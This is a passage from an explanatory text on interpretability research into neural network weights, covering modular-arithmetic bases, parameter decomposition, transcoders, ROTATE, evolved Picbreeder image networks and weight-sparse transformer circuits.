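This network was unusually easy to explain for several reasons. Its input and output weights were already labelled, since each starting vector belongs to a known number and each set of output weights to a known answer, whereas the InceptionV1 researchers had to work out most of their labels. The network also had few enough possible inputs to run them all. Most importantly, Nanda and colleagues knew that the task was modular addition, whose mathematics suggests the Fourier basis.

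Multiplication modulo 113 shows how much the choice of basis matters. Earlier studies used the ordinary Fourier basis to analyze networks trained on this task and found every frequency in use, which suggested a complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this was the wrong basis.

Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat, so every number except 0 is a power of 2. To multiply 3 by 4, we can write them as 2³ and 2² and add the exponents. This gives 2⁵, which equals 2 modulo 5, as does 12. Multiplication becomes addition when we list the nonzero numbers by their exponents, called discrete logarithms, instead of by size.

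Nguyen reordered the numbers this way, using powers of 3 modulo 113, before looking for waves. Both analyses used the same weights and activations.

| | Ordinary order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the starting vectors | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

About 80% of the networks that Nguyen trained from different random starting weights used this mechanism. Someone who did not know that the task was multiplication would have had no reason to try this order over any other, and the weights would still have looked like noise.

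Researchers who know to look for periodic solutions have found them in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to do modular addition with pictures. This network, too, grokked the task and used trigonometric identities to combine periodic features.

The measurements also rely on knowing the task. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tracks training with a "Fourier fraction", the share of the variation in a layer's activations that depends only on the sum a + b. Defining this quantity requires knowing that the sum matters. A neuron that computes cos(w(a + b)) scores 1, and one that computes cos(wa) scores 0. The product cos(wa)cos(wb) scores ½, because it equals half of cos(w(a + b)) plus half of cos(w(a − b)).

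Language models learn arithmetic from text, without anyone setting it as the task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that they represent a number as a point on a helix, with one coordinate that grows with the number and others that are waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first three periods stood out in the measurements, while the choice of 100 also relied on the fact that people write numbers in base ten.

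## A small language model's weights split into ten thousand parts

A language model has no single task that could suggest a basis, as addition did for Nanda and colleagues. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into simple parts and uses gradient descent to adjust them until only a few matter for any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used this method to split the layers of a small language model into about ten thousand parts.

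### Reading one direction and writing another

Each part is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an input x it computes

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

so it measures how much of direction v the input contains and writes that amount of direction u. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of such parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

We can write such a sum in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix returns its input unchanged. We can split it along the axes, with one part that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1), or along the diagonals, using the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The input (1, 0) needs only one part if we split along the axes, but both if we split along the diagonals. The input (1, 1) needs both parts of the axis split, but only one of the diagonal split. The better split therefore depends on which inputs the matrix receives, and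 we can't learn that from the matrix alone.

A matrix can also be split into more parts than it has dimensions. In the pentagon network, the second matrix turns two hidden numbers into five outputs. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, would give at most two parts. We can instead use five, each reading one corner of the pentagon and writing the matching output. When only feature 1 is active, the parts write 1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171 and 0.447. The bias of −0.447 and the ReLU set the last four outputs to zero. Those outputs would still be zero if we removed any of the four parts that write them, fully or partly, so this input needs only one part.

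### Which parts does an input need?

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Removing any combination of the other parts leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

One more matrix, Δ, holds whatever the parts leave out, so that everything adds up to the original weights exactly. Training keeps Δ small.

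For the next two requirements, they train a second network, the causal-importance function. It looks at the model's activations and gives every part a value g between 0 and 1 for each token. A value of 1 means that the part has to stay, and 0 means that anyone should be able to remove it. The method then picks a number m between g and 1 for each part, called its mask, and runs the model with

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

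plus a masked Δ. Training lowers the importance values while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. It measures the difference between the two sets of predictions by their KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical.

The masks can switch on any unimportant part during training, which penalises a decomposition that gives the right output only when all the unimportant parts are removed. Removing them all at once would be simpler, but it would not penalise this fault. Suppose the identity matrix receives inputs in many directions, and the decomposition gives each direction d its own part, ddᵀ. For the input (1, 0), the matching part alone correctly returns (1, 0). But if the part for the direction 45 degrees away is also on, it adds (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points the wrong way.

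In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trace the idea of splitting weights into parts to a 2025 method by Braun and colleagues, which used full-rank parts. Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced rank-one parts and random masks, which made the approach practical for harder toy models. The 2026 version also uses gradient ascent to find the permitted masks that damage the predictions most, then trains the parts to withstand them.

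A rank-one part can still do more than one thing. If two unrelated parts write to the same direction u, their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, is also rank-one. To discourage such merging, the method adds another penalty that grows slightly faster than how often a part is important, so two rarely needed parts are penalized less than one part that does both jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of simplicity and are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

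### About 200 parts per token

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and it was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The team split six matrices in each layer, four for attention and two for the MLP, making 24 in total. They left out the embedding matrix, which in this model also serves as the unembedding, so the 24 matrices hold only about 28 million of the parameters.

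The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used only 9,972. The four layers use 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 of them. On average, a token needs 205 parts, or 2.1% of those in use.

The parts together are not much shorter to write down than the original weights. Each part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The parts in use therefore hold between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, but one token needs fewer than 0.8 million of them.

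Bushnaq and colleagues checked how well the parts predict text without Δ. They also report "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training that the original model needed to become about as good as the decomposed one.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
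| Parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part at its importance value | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The result for all parts shows only that they nearly add up to the original weights. A harder test keeps only the parts that the method rates as important for each token. The loss then rises to 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The original model reached that loss after 11.8% of its training, so the important parts leave out much of what it learned later.

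Few papers on other methods report this measure. The closest comparison in the paper is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. But GPT-4 is a far larger model, so we can learn little from the two figures about which method is better.

The decomposition does worse the longer the search for harmful masks runs. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal.

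Bushnaq and colleagues think that a better decomposition could resist much more of this, but they do not want complete resistance. A long enough search can exploit random interference from parts that the model does not use, and ruling that out would also exclude decompositions that seem correct. They don't know how much resistance to require. In practice, they suggest requiring resistance to the removals that people are likely to make. This seems sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but whether a part counts as "unimportant" then depends on what that person plans to remove.

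### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder imitates an MLP using a wider layer whose features are rarely active. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the wider layer can compute things the original could not, so its features may not correspond to anything in the weights. By contrast, every combination of parameter parts is a set of weights the original architecture could have.

The researchers replaced all four MLPs with their parts or with transcoders and compared the increase in loss. For a given number of active pieces, the parts increased the loss less, under each of three ways of counting the pieces. But the researchers had trained the parts on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's activations, which gave the parts an advantage. When the training goals matched, the parts no longer performed better overall, though they did perform better when the test differed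 from the training goal.

An intruder test compared how coherent the parts are. In this test, a language model reads several texts that activate one part and one text that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. The parts did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, as long as the test ignored importance values below 0.1.

The parts have a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting. A transcoder given more features often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the size the researcher chose. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with room for half, twice and four times as many parts, the number of parts in use and the quality of the reconstruction stayed roughly the same.

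The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves often differ between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite a comparison of decompositions of this model from different random starts, in which the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for those they read. By the standard of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for sparse autoencoder features, a typical part does not reappear in another run. The ten thousand parts are therefore one useful way to divide up the weights, but not yet an inventory of what the model contains.

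### Attention that several heads share

The vectors that an attention layer compares are a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position, which the matrices W_Q and W_K produce. If each matrix is a sum of parts, then the comparison is a sum over pairs:

W_QᵀW_K = Σ v_Q (u_Q · u_K) v_Kᵀ

Each pair consists of one query part and one key part. The number u_Q · u_K measures how strongly the two interact, and we can calculate it separately for each attention head. In the model's second attention layer, W_Q has 15 parts in use and W_K has 48, which gives 720 pairs.

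Researchers often study attention one head at a time, and they would normally call one head in this layer a "previous token head" because it attends mostly to the token just before. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this behaviour comes largely from one query part and one key part, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In several heads, these two parts interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had little effect.

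The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and how far back those boundaries are differs between heads.

A third pair is more selective. Its query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its key part responds to the word "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", mainly in two heads, but they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The team noticed this mistake only when they followed how the two parts interacted on particular texts. Labels for each part alone would not have revealed it.

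### When a small circuit is misleading

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this prediction, and found that six were enough when they removed all the others. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position, and two make a pronoun more likely after "lost". With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

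The six parts alone do better than the whole model, which is suspicious. When the team searched for the worst way to switch the other parts partly back on, the probability of the answer fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer on their own, but they cannot counteract the parts that make other answers more likely.

The team then required the circuit to withstand the search, and it grew to 150 parts. It was still incomplete, because the worst masks lowered the probability to 0.443. A similar sentence about a prince gave a circuit of 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the 150-part circuit for the princess.

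Many methods for finding circuits check only that the selected pieces work when everything else is turned off. Two different circuits passed this check in the four-neuron network for exclusive-or. As in the princess example, the check can also make a computation look far simpler than it is.

Even the larger circuits do not give a full explanation. They show how strongly one part influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects the two, so nobody could calculate the model's output from such a diagram alone. The team describes its case studies as incomplete for this reason, and says the next thing to study is how parts interact at the nonlinearities.

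### Editing a smiley by hand

If a part reads one direction and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the write direction of one of these parts with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

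They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small low-rank change to a matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than an equally successful manual edit. A LoRA trained on only ten examples still did better than the manual edit on the tokens around the emoticons, but worse on other text.

They also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is therefore good evidence that this part does roughly what its label describes, but weak evidence that people can edit models this way in general.

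### Splitting only what one task uses

Fully decomposing even a small model takes a lot of computing power. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce this by looking only for parts that matter on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in a catch-all matrix. On the chosen inputs, training searches for the most harmful way to remove the catch-all, so the parts have to do the computation without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays in place, and training penalizes any unnecessary use of the parts.

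They tried this on the same four-layer model with CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The CSS decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language the divergence was at least 2, and on English the model tended to default to "the".

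Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both lines. The decomposition found 248 parts, some of which mattered for only one of the lines. When they swapped the write directions of two pairs of these parts, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

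Rewiring a part is a stronger test than removing one, because training did not optimize for parts that people could rewire. The decomposition also needed ordinary text. When the researchers ran it on the two lines alone, the parts still reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them also disturbed unrelated text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey note that short memorised phrases are easy to edit. If a model has several mechanisms for one task, as the four-neuron network did, the method may find only some of them and leave the rest in the catch-all.

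### Using activations to choose the split

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not determine how to split a model into parts. A matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and we cannot tell from the weights which decomposition matches the computations the model performs on its actual activations. For example, the identity matrix can be split along the axes or the diagonals, and we would need to know the inputs to choose between them.

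Bushnaq and colleagues also use data, because they run the model on text to find out which parts matter. But they judge a part by its effect on the final predictions, which may be many layers away. Cao and colleagues judge it at the matrix itself. They train one sparse list of features with two jobs. It has to reconstruct the activations near the matrix, as a sparse autoencoder does, and each feature also switches one part on or off. The parts that are on have to reproduce the matrix's output:

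ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. Every part therefore comes with a feature that says when it is in use.

The table compares the methods on one matrix from each of three models. It shows the share of correct answers on an intruder test, where guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-grounded parts | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
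| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Parts trained with worst-case masks | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen output feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the activation-grounded parts confined the change 6.7 times as well as removing randomly chosen parts, while the parts trained with worst-case masks did no better than random. The transcoder scored 2.5 on Qwen-3-8B, but on Gemma-2-2B it beat the new method by 4.3 to 2.7.

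These results suggest that the worst-case method does not yet work on larger models, at least when applied to a single matrix. However, Cao and colleagues ran it themselves, and its inventors might have trained it better. The features in the editing test also came from a sparse autoencoder that selects features by the same rule the new method uses, which may favour the new method.

More importantly, the two methods have different goals. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their parts describe what a matrix does to the activations it usually receives, but aren't guaranteed to account for the rest of the matrix, which could matter on unusual inputs.

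They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula. Its encoder weights supply the directions v, its decoder weights supply the directions u, and a part is on when the matching feature is active. Splitting weights and splitting activations are therefore less distinct than they first appear, though they still differ in whether the pieces have to add up to the original matrix.

For a larger demonstration, Cao and colleagues split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They examined a well-known circuit that identifies who receives something in sentences where one of two names appears twice. In two earlier heads, parts that detect repeated names fed into a later head, as the researchers expected from previous work. Deleting one query part and one key part from the later head largely removed the attention pattern they had predicted. Some parts were broader than the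 known mechanism. For example, one responds to the token after any name, not just after "John".

### Finding directions without any text

ROTATE searches for meaningful directions in a model's weights without running the model. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) apply it to one neuron at a time. They multiply the neuron's weight vector w by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

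Their clue is how unevenly the scores are spread, which they measure by kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Kurtosis is 0 for a bell-shaped spread of scores, 95 if one token in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0, and −2 if half of the tokens score 1 and half score 0. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than about 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

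ROTATE therefore turns w towards a direction with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from w. It then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, up to 50 times. For one neuron in Gemma-2-2B, it found several directions, including one for "until" and one for "negative". Runs from different random starts found similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 on a sample of 50 neurons.

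Avrahamy and colleagues ran the model to test whether the neurons use these directions. Removing the direction that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different direction left it almost unchanged. They also asked a language model to write texts that fit the description of each direction. These texts activated the neuron significantly more than other texts did for 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% of features from sparse autoencoders.

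The method can find only directions that correspond to words. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that track position in a text or regulate the model's confidence, and these may not correspond to any words.

In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the tokens that characterise a direction ranked outside the top 200 when the researchers scored the neuron's original weights directly. They take this as a sign that ROTATE reveals what a direct reading misses. But these tokens rank highly only in the turned direction, so only tests on text can show whether the neuron responds to what they describe.

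### Do explanations of weights need activations?

Avrahamy and colleagues see independence from data as an advantage, because a collection of text can give a biased picture of a neuron and takes a lot of computation to process. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can also miss what it does at moderate activation levels. In the team's comparisons, descriptions built from ROTATE's directions had their largest advantage over the strongest method of that kind at those moderate levels, winning 63% to 69% of the time.

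This is consistent with the argument that weights alone leave the choice open, because ROTATE also has to choose among many possible directions. It does so by assuming that the meaningful ones favour a small set of tokens. ROTATE can use this assumption because each output of the unembedding corresponds to a known token. Nanda and colleagues were similarly helped by knowing which numbers their network's inputs and outputs represented. A matrix in the middle of a model has such labels only if its directions happen to line up with the vocabulary. ROTATE's results were generally best in the middle and later layers.

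ROTATE finds the directions without using text, but explaining them still takes text, even where the vocabulary helps. The language model that wrote the descriptions was given each direction's top tokens and texts that activated it. So far, data-free methods can propose what a weight vector reads or writes, but people still have to run the model to find out when it does so and whether the output depends on it.

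## Networks with similar behaviour and more readable weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find readable parts in a model's existing weights. Another approach looks for different weights that do the same job. Researchers have compared image networks that draw the same picture, and language models that predict text about equally well, to see whether one set of weights can be much easier to read than another.

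### How a network draws a picture

The image networks are called compositional pattern producing networks. Each one takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre, and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel gives the whole picture.

A network of this kind produces only one picture, which shows its output for every possible input. Each hidden neuron's activation also depends only on the pixel's position, so we can display every neuron as a picture too.

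The neurons use a mixture of nonlinearities, including sines and bell-shaped Gaussians. A neuron that applies a Gaussian to x gives the same output at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so any pattern that depends on x only through that neuron has matching left and right sides.

Picbreeder was a website where people bred these networks. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more, and the site combined and mutated the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. The networks started small, and mutations occasionally added neurons and connections. The site set no target, and people could publish a picture for others to continue from.

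Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied three networks from the site, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first rewrote each network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. For each picture, they then took a second network with the same layers and nonlinearities but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

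The two networks output skulls that look the same, but their hidden neurons produce different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists in the later ones. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has irregular patchwork patterns in all 12 hidden layers, and the left and right sides match only in the output.

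### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. One weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes one eye wink. A weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. They chose the clearest examples from both networks for the paper, but also published all the others.

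We can therefore label some of the evolved network's weights directly, for example as "mouth opening", whereas the weights of InceptionV1 made sense only after researchers had labelled the neurons they connect. The label "mouth opening" describes the effect of changing the weight but does not explain how the network draws a mouth.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for something one mechanism could do, such as drawing the left and right sides of a skull independently. It is entangled if things that should vary separately affect each other. For example, in the network trained to draw an apple, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem. Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a unified factored representation.

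Three small networks that all compute the absolute value of x show the difference:

Unified: y = k·|x|, with k = 1

Fractured: y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1

Entangled: y = p·ReLU(x) + q·x, with p = 2 and q = −1

Each draws the same V shape, but they respond differently when we change a weight.

| Change | Steepness of right arm | Steepness of left arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
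| Unified: k from 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fractured: a from 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Entangled: q from −1 to −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the unified network has a weight that controls the steepness of the whole V. The fractured network's weights are also easy to read, but nothing in them keeps the two arms equally steep.

### Is the comparison fair?

Gradient descent trained the network only to match the pixels of one skull picture, and a single picture contains no information about which changes to it would be meaningful. On Picbreeder, mutations changed the weights, and people kept the networks whose offspring they liked. This selection favoured networks in which small weight changes produce sensible pictures, which is close to what the test measures.

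The comparison shows that a network with readable weights can draw this skull, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent is at fault. Kumar and colleagues also do not blame gradient descent alone. They cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed image. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

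The trained weights might be orderly in another basis, like those of the network for modular addition. When Kumar and colleagues viewed the hidden layers along their principal components, the patterns were only slightly more organised. They also changed columns of the weight matrices in random directions, which is like varying one weight in a randomly rotated basis. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still became distorted. These tests make a hidden order less likely but can't rule it out. For example, random rotations would not have found the order in Nguyen's network for modular multiplication.

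It is unclear whether any of this applies to large models, which learn from many examples. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might do better by representing their symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggested testing this but did not run the experiment.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from inconsistent answers. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. The researchers point out that it may have one general method for adding, or separate methods that now all work, possibilities that its answers alone cannot distinguish.

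There is also some evidence against the hypothesis. The network for modular addition learned by gradient descent, yet it uses the same few waves for all pairs of numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers tend to keep independent factors separate. Suppose a text depends on five independent hidden facts, each with three possible states. Storing a probability for each of the 243 combinations takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but tracking each fact separately takes only 10. One of the paper's experiments compares representations of exactly these two sizes. But it looks for order in the activations, and a model with orderly activations could still have weights that are hard to read.

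### Later tests with small networks

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can produce partly orderly image networks if the wiring and depth are right. They repeatedly removed one neuron from a pair with similar patterns and retrained the rest. In one network this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were more symmetric. The best depth depended on the picture, and networks a few layers shallower or deeper did worse.

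To score a network, they changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three Picbreeder images, while theirs scored above zero. The score is a rough measure, because a weight that has almost no effect also passes the test.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. This produced more regular patterns in a network that draws the butterfly. It also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. With weight decay, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps (medians over eight runs). The step count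 excludes the computation used to train the second network.

An orderly network may also be easier to change. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new pattern and back, using only part of the input range, and measured how much worse the networks became on the rest. One test used the absolute value function, whose graph is a V, with training only on the right arm. Networks built by hand to treat both arms alike forgot much less about the left arm than networks trained from scratch.

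The new patterns, such as a V with a different slope, suited the orderly networks. An asymmetric pattern or too large a change of slope could break the symmetry. Whether a network counts as orderly therefore depends partly on which changes someone expects to make later.

Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced the human visitors with AI agents. The agents returned to the same kinds of images more often than people did, but they evolved an image of a skull that changed smoothly when the researchers perturbed its network. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), the paper about this experiment, used the same kind of small image network as the original site. The result may therefore not need human judges, but the experiment did not test larger networks.

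### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The second comparison uses language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations, so that about a quarter were nonzero at each place where they applied the limit.

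A neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few connections. Spreading one concept over many neurons, as InceptionV1 does with cars, would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

To test whether this makes the models easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them.

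The search gives every node a switch and sets the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty for each node that stays on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over ordinary code. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predict code about equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given loss on the tasks. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the corresponding task, so the model uses those nodes.

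### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in two steps. After `print("hello`, for example, the model has to output either a double or a single quotation mark before the closing bracket.

First, two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

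Then an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head attends to the token with a large key, which is the opening mark. The head copies the value from that token, and the value's sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

For example, suppose the match between query and key scores 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If a double mark has value 1, a single mark −1 and all other tokens 0, the head outputs 0.94 after a double mark and −0.94 after a single one. With a positive weight from this output to the double closing mark and a negative weight to the single one, the matching closing mark gets the higher score.

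Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all code. This increased the model's loss by 0.000026, whereas setting the query to zero increased it by 0.000147. The two neurons and the attention head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. Someone could plausibly trace all 41 without knowing the task in advance.

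Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It detects opening square brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. One bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two brackets in 20 tokens also give 0.1. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It does, and so do dense models of similar ability, so they may use a similar method.

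These examples are favourable because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task.

### Small circuits can still mislead

A small circuit is useful only if the whole model computes the answer in the same way. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tried the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model must continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The equivalent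 task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Training would not have taught the model the nonsense task, so the search seems to have built a circuit for it from parts that do other things. In real tasks, some nodes also represented something different once the rest of the model was switched off. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

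Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. These sentences always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%.

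Drori mostly set unused nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues kept them at their average values. He found zeros usually gave smaller circuits but thinks averages might be more faithful. His results are evidence against the search, but he says they don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost", from a model with ordinary dense weights, had the same problem.

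### Testing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time, instead of searching for circuits, and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and work reliably on text that the language model had not seen.

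| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The exact percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models was the same with every rule-writing model tested. Part of the gap arises because removing one weight from a dense model usually has very little effect, so there is less to describe. This makes dense weights hard to read one by one, though a group of them might still have a clear function.

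In the sparse code model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers. Its nine input weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, so the weights give more detail than the neuron's label.

A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Even by this limited standard, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. But the rules could only refer to nearby tokens, so a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would have no reliable rule, even if a person could easily describe when it matters.

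### What readability costs

With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero gives smaller, more readable circuits but worse predictions. Improving both requires a larger model, and making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights achieves this.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered across its matrices. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind to catch up.

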